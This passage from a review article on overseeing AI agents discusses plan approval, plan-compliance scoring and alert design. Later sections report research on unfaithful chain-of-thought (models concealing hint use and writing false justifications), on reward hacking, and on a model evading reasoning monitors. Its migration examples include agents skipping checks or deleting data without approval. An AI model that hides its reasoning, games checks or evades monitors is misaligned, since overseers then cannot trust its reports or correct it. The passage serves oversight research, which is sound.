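| The run violates a condition of the plan | S2 has ended, and 60 customers are missing |
| The run violates a standing policy | The agent tries to send customer data to a server outside the company |
| There is a new opportunity | A colleague has already loaded the records, so S2 is unnecessary |
| An adversary is active | An intruder is reading the backup |
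| One of these is likely to happen later | At its present speed, the copy will still be running when the shops open |
| A contingency plan applies | The database has rejected records, so the agent should write them to a file |
| The monitoring system has a problem | No data has arrived from the new database for five minutes |
| The user asked for a report | S3 has passed |

The last category exists because the person has information that the software lacks. Even confirmation that the plan is on track can be valuable, because it supports a decision to continue.

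An assistant that raised an alert for every such event would soon be ignored or switched off. Wilkins and colleagues therefore distinguish the value of information, which is how much it helps the user make a decision, from the value of an alert, which also takes into account how disruptive it would be to interrupt the user at that moment. When the data manager is dealing with a security breach, a message about a slow copy may be worth reading but not worth an interruption. An alert can also be valuable when it contains no new information. A week after the copy, the database administrator has to approve S5 and may have forgotten that 60 customers have invalid postcodes, so a reminder would be useful.

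Wilkins and colleagues built two assistants on this principle. One helps Army commanders follow hundreds of soldiers and vehicles, and the other monitors a small team of robots. Both use rules from military experts and thresholds that the user can change, and they sort alerts into a few priority levels. They don't calculate an alert's exact value because nobody could list all the possible decisions and their outcomes.

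The Army assistant keeps the number of alerts down in several ways:

- It ignores small deviations. By default, a unit has to be 150 metres out of position or 30 seconds late.
- It suppresses repeats, for 90 seconds after an alert about hostile forces and 120 seconds after one about friendly forces.
- It stops counting an alert as known to the user after 12 minutes, because the user may have forgotten it.
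- It combines alerts about several small units into one about the larger unit they belong to.
- It treats the hostile forces near a unit as one threat, and raises another alert only if that threat becomes much stronger or closer.

Simple distance checks also produced far too many friendly-fire warnings, because friendly units are often close together. The assistant warns only when a unit has left its assigned area and come within weapons range of another.

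The robot assistant uses different thresholds for alerting the software and the person. If a robot loses sight of the vehicle it is chasing, its controller needs that information immediately so that it can search. The human operator gets an alert only if the robot hasn't found the vehicle after a set time. In the migration, the controller could similarly retry a dropped connection up to the limit and contact the manager only if the last attempt fails.

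Wilkins and colleagues tested the Army assistant in a detailed 90-minute battle simulation. More than 45,000 events reached the assistant's first filter, which passed 13,000 on for analysis. The battalion commander's assistant raised 73 alerts, while a company's assistant raised 36 and a platoon's raised 7. The developers and their military experts judged that fewer than 10% of alerts were unwanted and that the assistant had missed nothing important. For comparison, Wilkins and colleagues cite a study of a children's intensive care unit in which 86% of alarms were false.

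The figures show that a plan can help software filter a large stream of data, but they are weaker evidence that the alerts suited a commander's needs. The people who judged the alerts had helped develop the system, and no commander used it in combat. Even 73 alerts in 90 minutes is one every 74 seconds. The robot assistant did run on physical robots, and its alerts about robots that had stopped reporting were useful for finding faults.

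Suppressing repeat alerts for a fixed time needs care with software agents, because an agent could switch the application over and delete the old table within the 120 seconds after an alert. A controller for the migration could combine the 60 missing customers into one alert and suppress repeats during S2, but any attempt to start S4 or S5 with customers missing should raise a new alert immediately. Such exceptions also have to be rare, because even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when real faults are rare.

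### Whether approving a plan gives control

An approval step like Osprey's prevents the agent from acting until a person agrees, so it prevents mistakes only if that person can recognize a bad plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. An agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo helped them with six simulated tasks, including exchanging currency, setting an alarm and planning a trip. Three of the agent's six initial plans were flawed.

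The study had four groups of participants. One accepted whatever the agent planned and did, one could correct its actions during the run, one could edit the plan beforehand, and one could do both. The table shows the percentage of correct results for three of the tasks and the average for all six.

| Task | No involvement | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
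| Alarm (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip (correct plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan mentioned both transactions but put them in one step, and the controller turned each main step into exactly one action. The agent therefore left out a transaction unless someone split the step. A tutorial had explained the rule, and the interface had a button for splitting steps, yet about nine in ten participants who could edit the plan ended with a wrong result.

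Participants also had to say whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. Of those who couldn't edit the currency plan, 80% to 89% trusted it, although it never worked. One participant wrote of the plans, "I do not find any space for improvement." He et al. suspect that the clear, logical layout made flawed plans look reliable.

In the three tasks with flawed plans, only 3% to 27% of participants had calibrated trust, compared with 75% to 97% for the correct plans. The first range probably understates how well calibrated participants were, because He and colleagues counted trust as a mistake whenever a plan fell short of the top rating. One of the flawed plans, for paying a credit card bill, led to a correct result in 78% of fully automatic runs, so trusting it was usually justified. The currency task is better evidence because its unedited plan failed every time.

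Editing also damaged good plans. All three correct plans had a perfect average rating of 5 before editing and averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 afterwards. In the alarm task, editing these plans significantly reduced the number of correct results. Participants who could edit plans reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration, and less confidence in the plans. They were no better at telling good plans from bad ones.

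Correcting actions during the run helped most in the trip task, where the plan was right but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Such faults were common. Of 717 runs with a top-rated plan, 235 still ended in a wrong result, nearly all because the agent got the details of an action wrong or chose an action the software couldn't carry out. Nobody could have found these faults by reading the plan. Even so, more than three quarters of the participants who could correct actions in the trip task did not get a correct result.

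The exact rates won't carry over to current agents. GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model, and a newer one should write fewer flawed plans. A database administrator also knows databases better than an online participant knows an unfamiliar planning tool, and has more at stake than a bonus of five pence per correct answer. But the currency plan failed because of how the controller interpreted it, and expertise in the task doesn't help a supervisor see that kind of fault.

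He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action next to each step, or letting the agent complete a simulated run before the user decides. Both would help in the migration. The words "copy the records" look harmless, but a manager who sees the command with "on error: skip" could object. A practice run on a copy of the databases would show the 60 missing customers before anyone approved the migration.

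### Repairing a run with help from a person

Venkatesan and colleagues studied what a person can achieve by intervening after a run has gone wrong. They chose 38 computer tasks on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed and ran them through PLOVER without human help. The agent failed or only partly completed 26 of them. The paper's first author then supervised new runs of those tasks, giving short instructions, marking places on screenshots and editing plans.

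Of these runs, 17 became complete successes, six became partial successes, and three still failed. The author intervened about twice per task, and each intervention took less than 30 seconds. Marking a screenshot helped when the agent had confused two similar menus or cells, which are hard to distinguish in words.

Venkatesan and colleagues present the result as an upper bound on what this kind of repair can achieve, not as typical performance. The supervisor had helped build the system and knew that each task had already gone wrong. The intervention times also exclude time spent watching for mistakes. In an earlier trial with six users, most struggled to judge whether the agent was making any progress.

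Some of the 17 successes might also have happened without help. PLOVER had completed 12 of the original 38 tasks unaided, although the agent in the earlier tests had failed all of them. Because these were two different systems, the comparison doesn't show how often a second attempt succeeds by chance. A fair test would need new runs of the other 26 tasks with nobody intervening. The study shows that an expert can often rescue a run with small corrections, but not how much the visible plan contributed, because the same expert never tried to repair the runs without it.

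Yang and colleagues tested TaskVM with ordinary users, who saw its desired, protected and observed facts instead of a list of steps. The interface also labels each action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. In the migration, S2 is reversible, and S5 is irreversible without a working backup. Once new customers have signed up, S4 is compensatable rather than reversible, because going back also means copying their records into the old database.

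Thirty-seven participants used both TaskVM and a conventional chat interface with replayed runs, so the agent's results were the same in both. With TaskVM, they felt significantly more able to recover from errors and trusted the agent more. The labels could justify their confidence in recovery, since they describe which recovery operations exist. The extra trust is harder to interpret, because the agent was no more reliable.

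### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires logging and human oversight for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people qualify for credit. An agent that only moves a customer database would not normally count as high-risk.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the organization that uses the system. The article doesn't require the logs to include plan versions or reasons for a revision, so an operator who wants them has to add them.

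Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
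- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state

An approval button covers only part of this list, and the currency task shows how little it may do against automation bias.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

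The requirement for a safe state is useful for any agent, because stopping the software is not always enough. A safe stop during S2 would also have to let the application write to the old database again.

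## Measuring whether the agent follows its plan

A supervisor who approves a plan, or follows it on a screen, relies on the agent to carry it out. A developer can measure beforehand how often an agent does so by running it on many tasks and scoring each run against the plan. Liu and colleagues did this in *From Plan to Action*, using 21,120 runs in which SWE-agent repaired software. The plans came from people, unlike those that Oota and colleagues studied, which the agents declared themselves.

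### Three scores and their mean

SWE-agent's standard plan is to navigate (N), reproduce the bug with a new test (R), patch (P) and validate (V). Software turns each run into a string of these letters, called its Langutory, and calculates three scores.

Plan phase compliance (PPC) is the share of planned phases that occur at least once:

PPC = planned phases that occur / all planned phases

Plan order compliance (POC) depends on when each phase first occurs. The software lists these positions in the order of the plan and finds the longest series of them that increases:

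POC = length of that series / all planned phases

Plan phase fidelity (PPF) falls when the agent does something outside the plan:

PPF = planned phases / (planned phases + outside phases that occur)

Overall plan compliance (PC) is the geometric mean of the three:

PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3)

In one published example, an agent running on DeepSeek-R1 produced the string NR₂PV₃PV. It found the code, wrote and ran a test, edited the code and tested the edit. It then edited the code again to cover some unusual cases and repeated the test. All three scores are 1 because returning to an earlier phase doesn't lower them.

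Another agent began with reproduction at step 1 and didn't navigate until step 5. The patch came at step 8 and validation at step 10. In the order N, R, P, V, the positions are 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing series is 1, 8, 10, so POC is 3/4. Every planned phase occurs and nothing else does, so:

PC = (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.91

A third agent navigated for three steps, made one edit and submitted it without any test. Two of the four phases occur, in the right order, which gives 0.5 for PPC, 0.5 for POC and 1 for PPF:

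PC = (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

Neither of these two agents fixed its bug. The formula penalizes a skipped phase twice, once for being missing and once for not being in the right place. Even so, an agent that leaves out half its plan scores 0.63, so a score of 0.63 doesn't necessarily mean that the agent followed most of its plan.

### Seven changes to the plan

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, a coding model with 24 billion parameters. Each model worked on 497 bugs from SWE-bench Verified with the standard plan and with seven variations of it.

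| Variation | Bugs fixed, compared with the standard plan |
|---|---|
| No plan | Slightly fewer for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, far fewer for the DeepSeek models and especially R1 |
| Reproduction removed | Clearly fewer for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small; fewer for DeepSeek-V3; far fewer for R1 |
| Validation removed | Far fewer for GPT-5 mini, slightly fewer for DeepSeek-V3; Devstral-small lost less than it did without reproduction; R1 fixed the fewest of the four |
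| Project's existing tests added at the start and end | Almost as many for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, fewer for DeepSeek-V3, very few for R1 |
| Summary of changes added at the end | About the same for three models, far fewer for R1 |
| Patch moved before reproduction | Somewhat fewer for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small; 196 instead of 191 for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Standard plan repeated every five steps | More |

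The next table gives average overall compliance for four of the variations. Each run is scored against the plan the agent received. The first number is for runs that fixed the bug, and the second is for runs that didn't.

| Variation | GPT-5 mini | Devstral-small | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction removed | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.80 / 0.76 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.63 |
| Validation removed | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.68 / 0.46 |
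| Patch moved before reproduction | 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.84 / 0.81 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.49 |
| Standard plan repeated | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.92 / 0.91 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.71 / 0.42 |

Small differences in the number of bugs fixed are weak evidence, because an agent's results vary even when it repeats the same plan. Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times. GPT-5 mini had the same outcome all three times on 401 of the 497 bugs, but DeepSeek-R1 did so on only 287. DeepSeek-V3 fixed five more bugs with the reordered plan, but this difference is probably noise. On the bugs where its three standard runs agreed, its success rate was 38.3% with the standard plan and 38% with the reordered one.

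DeepSeek-R1's low scores mostly reflect malformed tool calls, so they are little use for judging the effect of plans. An agent can't follow any plan if its commands don't execute. When the plan left out reproduction, the model wrote malformed calls in 349 runs, which usually ended early with repeated errors. When the plan had a summary added at the end, it wrote them in 413 runs.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a bad plan does more harm than no plan. GPT-5 mini's results support this better than R1's. GPT-5 mini lost few fixes when it had no plan, but many when it had a plan that left out validation. According to them, it depends on validation to notice wrong patches and improve them before it submits.

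Adding sensible steps to the plan didn't reliably help either. DeepSeek-V3 did worse when the plan told it to run the project's existing tests first. Liu and colleagues suspect that the long test output led the model to focus on setting up the test environment instead of on the bug.

### Habit or obedience

The runs without a plan show what each model does by default. Devstral-small usually went through navigation, reproduction, patch and validation, with some other phases in between. GPT-5 mini did much the same but often skipped reproduction. The two DeepSeek models mostly navigated and then patched. Liu and colleagues attribute these workflows to training, which may have included successful repairs of similar bugs or even the same ones.

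A high compliance score can therefore mean that the plan happened to match the model's habit. The reordered plan tests this for Devstral-small. With the standard plan repeated every five steps, its successful runs averaged an order score of 0.99. When the plan put the patch before reproduction, the average fell to 0.75. An agent that keeps to N, R, P, V when the plan is N, P, R, V scores exactly 0.75, because the planned phases first occur at positions 1, 3, 2 and 4. Devstral-small apparently kept its usual order almost every time.

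Its overall compliance fell only from 0.92 to 0.84 because the agent's phases still matched the plan. A supervisor who saw a score of 0.84 would be unlikely to suspect that the agent had ignored the only new instruction.

A better test is to change the plan and see whether the behaviour changes with it. For a single step, a developer can calculate:

influence = share of runs with the step when the plan includes it − share when the plan omits it

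Suppose one agent tests its work in 95% of runs when the plan includes testing and in 93% when it doesn't. A second agent tests in 60% of runs when the plan includes testing and in 5% when it doesn't. The first agent complies more often, but including testing in the plan raises its testing rate by only 2 percentage points, compared with 55 for the second. If the operator of the migration needs the agent to perform an unusual check, the second agent's result is more encouraging, although 60% is still too low for a check that protects customer data.

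DeepSeek-V3 resembles the second agent. Without a plan, most of its runs only navigated and patched, which scores 0.63 against the standard plan. When the plan was repeated, it averaged about 0.84. The instructions evidently led it to include phases it would otherwise have skipped, though its score stayed below Devstral-small's.

The same comparison shows that the plan had some influence on the models with strong habits. When the plan left out reproducing the bug, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often did so anyway, but less often than when they had no plan. When the plan put running the existing tests before navigation, GPT-5 mini ran the tests first, whereas Devstral-small navigated first.

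Liu and colleagues suggest that the original instructions lose influence as the context fills with files, error messages and earlier reasoning. The improvement with reminders supports this, because repeating the plan makes it more prominent without changing its content. However, none of the eight settings included a neutral reminder such as "continue with the task", so part of the gain could come from the interruption itself.

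An operator could run a similar test on a practice copy of the customer database by adding a harmless step to the plan that no model is likely to have learned, such as writing the row count to a file with a particular name before S4. If the file appears only when the plan includes that step, the plan caused the action. The operator should also try moving or removing the real checks, since an agent may follow an unusual instruction and still perform S3 only because it learned to in training.

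### When departures help

A plan can help an agent even if the agent doesn't follow it closely. The DeepSeek models followed the standard plan less closely than Devstral-small did, yet removing the plan reduced their number of successful fixes more. Without it, their runs were shorter and often ended prematurely. Liu and colleagues think a plan can guide a model's reasoning at each step even if the model doesn't carry out every phase, although they didn't test this explanation. For instance, an agent that expects to test its patch later may read the code more carefully first.

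The link between compliance and success also varies by agent. Under the standard plan, successful runs had significantly higher compliance for Devstral-small (p = 0.00001) and DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.032). They also had higher compliance for DeepSeek-V3, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.60). For GPT-5 mini, failed runs were slightly more compliant (p = 0.285). These results don't support the paper's claim that following the plan helps all four agents. Even the significant differences may partly reflect failure lowering compliance, because an agent that gets stuck before it has a patch never reaches validation.

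Bug difficulty plausibly explains GPT-5 mini's pattern. On easy bugs, where the report often identifies the faulty code, the model tends to skip reproduction and go straight to the patch. On hard bugs, it follows the plan more closely but also fails more often. Judging the model by its compliance would penalize it for saving time on easy bugs.

GPT-5 mini fixed 34 bugs only when it worked without a plan, Devstral-small 28, DeepSeek-V3 23 and DeepSeek-R1 11. After Liu and colleagues excluded bugs with inconsistent outcomes under the standard plan, these counts fell to 4, 16, 4 and 7, respectively. In the cases they inspected, the agent with a plan wrote a faulty reproduction test and then kept changing its patch to satisfy that test. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch.

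Skipping the test was the better choice in those runs, but it may not show good judgement. Liu and colleagues warn that the model may have memorized the fix from its training data. Chance could also explain some cases. The total number of runs implies that each model tried each bug only once without a plan. If a model fixes a bug one time in five, it has about a 51% chance of failing three times in a row, and it may then succeed on the next attempt regardless of the plan.

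The result for the reordered plan is similarly ambiguous. Devstral-small did not postpone reproducing the bug, as that plan required. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a preference for an effective workflow, since a test written before the patch helps confirm the bug. But a model that always worked in that order would behave the same way. Telling these explanations apart would require tasks on which the model's usual order is clearly worse.

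### Less familiar bugs

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on 31 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, whose bugs are harder and less likely to be in the models' training data. Compliance was 13% lower on average across all settings. The DeepSeek models spent most of their effort alternating between navigation and patching, and often never reached validation. Agents also gave up early on writing their own tests and used the project's existing ones instead.

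The drop may have occurred because familiar bugs trigger familiar workflows, but the tasks are also harder, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Thirty-one tasks are too few for a precise estimate.

Part of the drop may come from the formula. Running existing tests counts as a phase outside the plan unless the plan mentions it. An agent that navigates, patches and then runs the project's tests gets 0.5 for PPC, 0.5 for POC and 4/5 for PPF. Its overall score is about 0.58, lower than the 0.63 it would get if it skipped the tests.

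### What the scores miss

The string NRPVP has perfect compliance because only first occurrences matter. In such a run, the agent tests one patch, then edits the code again and submits the new version untested. The migration would have the same gap if the agent counted the rows and then ran another copy.

The scores also don't measure what happens inside a phase. A test that passes no matter what the code does still counts as validation. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a coding agent's run into searching, reading and editing, and compares each stage with the known correct patch. The comparison can show that an agent searched in the wrong place, which a phase label can't. But it requires a correct patch, so it suits benchmarks better than live work.

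The formula also does not account for how much damage a departure causes. The table below applies the formula to five runs of the migration, where B stands for the backup, C for the copy, V for the comparison, A for switching the application and D for the deletion.

| Run | What happened | Overall compliance | What a revision record would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCVAD | The counts matched | 1 | No revision was needed |
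| BCVAD | The agent found 9,940 rows and continued | 1 | No revision allowed S4 to start after a failed check |
| BCDVA | The agent deleted the old copy straight after S2 | 0.93 | Nobody approved the early deletion |
| BCAD | The agent skipped the comparison | 0.86 | Nobody approved the omission |
| BCVA | The administrator decided to keep the old copy | 0.86 | The administrator approved the change before the agent finished |

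The early deletion is probably the most dangerous of these departures, yet it lowers the score by only 0.07. The formula compares every run with the original plan, so the last two runs have the same score, although the agent took an unauthorized shortcut in one and obeyed the administrator in the other.

### Scoring against the plan in force

One existing measure allows for a change of plan. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads the whole run, finds the plan and judges whether the agent kept to it. If replanning was necessary, an agent can still get the top score by following the revised plan exactly. Liu and colleagues object that such judges are expensive and potentially unstable, whereas their own formula gives the same result every time.

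Letting the agent's new plan replace the old one is also risky, because a lenient judge could give full marks to an agent that writes a plan without S3 and then follows it. The judge has to decide whether the revision was necessary from the text of the run, much of which the agent wrote.

Revision records would make this judgement easier. An engineering blog post, tianpan.co's *Plan-and-Execute Is Marketing, Not Contract* (2026), proposes that every departure go through a single function that writes a record of it. If these are full revision records, software can score a run in this way:

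1. It compares each action with the version of the plan in force at that moment.
2. It counts a step as complete only if a raw result confirms the step's expected effect.
3. It checks that each departure has a record from before the action, and that someone with the right authority approved it where the rules require approval.
4. It reports departures without a valid record separately from approved revisions.

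With this measure, the run in which the administrator kept the old copy would have one approved revision and no violations. The run that skipped the comparison would have one silent departure, and the run that continued with 9,940 rows would have a failed check followed by a forbidden step.

A single combined score would be misleading, because one unrecorded deletion matters more than ten recorded retries. The report should also include the number of plan revisions. Otherwise, an agent could rewrite its plan before every action and appear to follow it perfectly.

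These scores would not distinguish an agent that follows the plan from one that would have taken the same steps anyway. An agent that always counts rows after a copy will satisfy S3 whether or not the plan influences it, so the developer would still need to vary the plan.

### Newer and larger models

The four models were small or already old when the study appeared. DeepSeek-V3 dates from 2024 and the other three from 2025. Larger models from 2025 were considerably stronger. In nilenso's *Reference Tables*, an analysis of 730 SWE-bench Pro tasks, GPT-5 succeeded on 36% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 44%.

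No one seems to have replicated the compliance study on newer models. The closest experiment used SAGE, the method in which a model turns its first attempt at a bug into a plan for a second attempt. Salesforce, whose researchers developed SAGE, reports that these plans improved results on SWE-bench Verified for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the SAGE paper, *Self-Abstraction from Grounded Experience for Plan-Guided Policy Refinement* (Hayashi, Pang and colleagues, 2025), measures how many bugs the agents fixed, not whether they followed the steps. The plans also contain what the model learned about the bug on its first attempt, so a model could use that information to write a better patch while ignoring the order of the plan.

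Newer models will probably score higher on the standard plan, since the newest model in the LivePlan study rarely skipped a phase. But a model that had learned the standard workflow well would score just as high without reading the plan. A replication would therefore need to test the reordered and shortened plans as well as the standard one, preferably with several runs of each.

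## Finding out what a learned policy is acting on

A developer who changes the written plan and watches the agent can learn whether the plan influences it, but not what else the agent is acting on. Suppose the migration agent skips the comparison in S3. It may have treated the tool's success message as proof, fallen back on a habit from training, or dropped the step because its instructions mention a deadline. The logged actions would be the same in all three cases, but each would need a different fix.

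Unlike the robot that stacked lettered blocks, a language model has no stored program that its operator could read. If it has planned several steps ahead, the plan exists only in its activations, which carry no labels. The model may also have no plan and produce a plausible next step each time. The five steps on the operator's screen and the model's stated reasons are both outputs of the computation that the operator wants to understand.

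Researchers have tried four approaches to this problem. They read the text a model writes while it reasons, search its activations for a plan, replace the network with a program people can read, or build the system so that part of each decision has to pass through language.

### Testing whether the reasoning text is faithful

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes faithfulness as how closely the written steps match the mechanism that produced the answer. Nobody can read that mechanism directly, so researchers look for behaviour that the written steps don't explain.

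Researchers can test whether a model depends on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short or inserting an error, then letting the model finish. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on the part that was removed or changed. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that models in such experiments could still reach the correct answer.

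Another method is to ask a model contradictory questions in separate conversations. If it argues convincingly in one that river A is longer than river B, and in the other that B is longer than A, something other than the written arguments must have produced at least one of the answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* looked for such inconsistencies on standard questions. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

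The best-known figures come from planted hints. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers the same question again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B.
3. If the answer changes, the researcher concludes that the hint influenced it.
4. The researcher checks whether the reasoning text acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of runs in which the model acknowledges the hint, out of those where the hint changed its answer. If a hint changes 200 answers and the model acknowledges it in 50 of those runs, the rate is 25%.

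Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that this was the average rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a 2025 Anthropic study. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 39%. The unfaithful explanations were longer than the faithful ones, so detail was not a sign of honesty. Anthropic's researchers also rewarded models in training for giving wrong answers that followed the hints. The models learned to exploit the hints but acknowledged doing so in fewer than 2% of cases. They often wrote false justifications for the wrong answers instead, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame.

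Young repeated the hint test on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, about 29% of the runs that contained one. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training method than on its size. Models acknowledged only 35.5% of hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9% of hints that appealed to the user's opinion.

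A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress what they have recognized. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that final answers are short and people don't expect them to list every influence. Either way, a supervisor who sees only the agent's closing message misses much of the available evidence.

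These percentages depend on who or what judges whether a text "acknowledges" a hint. Young compared three automatic classifiers on the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints about the user's opinion, agreement between classifiers fell as low as a kappa of 0.06, barely better than chance. A difference of a few points between two models therefore means little, but the gap between 40% and 90% is too large to be explained by the choice of classifier.

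Researchers also disagree about whether a missing acknowledgement makes a text unfaithful. Exame describes a 2026 paper by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who point out that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. A model told that B is correct might search for an argument that leads to B, write it down and then base its answer on it, so the text would contribute to the answer. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. The objection matters for a theory of how models reason, but it is less useful to a supervisor. If the migration agent skips S3 because of a deadline and writes a sensible argument about trusting the copying tool, the supervisor will try to fix the tool rather than address the deadline.

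### When a model has to think out loud

Following a multiple-choice hint takes hardly any reasoning, whereas an agent's work can take a lot. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) base their argument on this difference in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes. They distinguish between a model needing to think out loud (necessity) and tending to do so (propensity).

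Nearly all leading language models are transformers. While a transformer produces one token (a word or part of a word), information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can return to the early layers only if the model writes something down and reads it back, so a sufficiently long series of dependent steps must pass through the written text. That text is usually readable because models learn from human language. Korbak and colleagues conclude that current models can't complete sufficiently hard tasks without leaving traces that people can understand by default, but they acknowledge that the text may still omit the incriminating part of the reasoning.

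For easier tasks, the monitor depends on the model's propensity to reason in writing, which is less reliable than its need to. Hint tests don't distinguish propensity from need, so low scores on them don't show that a model could plan an elaborate sabotage without writing out its reasoning. An agent might have to work out in writing how to hide the loss of 60 customers from several other monitors. But some harmful actions need little thought, and an agent could skip S3 without any written reasoning.

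Korbak and colleagues presented no measurements of their own. Later work has supplied some. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, reports that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. Monitorability is the degree to which an overseer can tell what a system is doing, and it differs from faithfulness because a text can omit many influences yet still expose a planned violation. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the accompanying paper, multiplies two rates to measure it:

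share of bad runs that the monitor catches × share of harmless runs that it lets pass

A monitor that catches 90% of the bad runs and passes 95% of the harmless ones scores 0.86. One that never raises an alarm scores 0, even when bad runs are so rare that its accuracy is misleadingly high. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes checks that are easier to run and cover two components of monitorability, legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer).

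### Why monitorability is falling

Korbak and colleagues warned that a model's written reasoning is a fragile source of evidence about what it is acting on. Training that rewards only correct results does nothing to keep that reasoning readable. If training also rewards reasoning for looking acceptable, the model may learn to leave out the unacceptable parts while still acting on them. A new architecture could also let the model reason for longer without writing anything.

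In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that leading models had little ability to shape their reasoning text on request, which suggested that they would also have trouble hiding things in it. Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra was harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought, was less likely to include incriminating information in it, and sometimes succeeded in evading monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to.

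OpenAI stresses that this finding comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitors. It found no evidence that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning. This fits the distinction between necessity and propensity. OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, receiving about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But if those flags depend partly on the reasoning text, a model that writes less incriminating text would receive fewer of them without behaving any better.

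The architecture has also become a concern. Astra uses looped transformers, which can pass information through the same layers several times before writing the next word. The safety experts whom Fortune (2026) interviewed feared mainly that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until models no longer needed to write down their reasoning. They were less worried about Astra itself.

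The trend probably extends beyond one model. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studied how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning and how well they control the reasoning they do write. Greater ability at either is an indirect sign of lower monitorability. Better text prediction in pretraining and some architectural changes improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reported on tests that the UK's AI Security Institute runs before models are released. Many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster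 than the institute had expected.

Reading an agent's reasoning can make a monitor worse at catching violations. Exame reports a simulated security test in which a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of records, so the size of the effect is uncertain. It also did not explain the result. A plausible written justification may have persuaded the monitor, and two models from the same family may share blind spots. In other experiments, the reasoning sometimes exposed problems that the actions alone did not. A developer can test whether reasoning helps a particular monitor by running it on the same violations with and without the reasoning.

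An operator learns much more when an agent's text admits a shortcut than when it doesn't mention one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent intends to skip a check in 10 of every 100 runs and writes this down in 4 of them. A monitor that reads the text will catch those 4. The agent will still skip the check in 6 of the other 96 runs, so the absence of an admission lowers the risk only from 10% to about 6%. The controller should stop a run if the agent writes that it will take a shortcut, but it shouldn't unlock S4 just because the agent seems conscientious in its text.

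### A box-pushing network that plans

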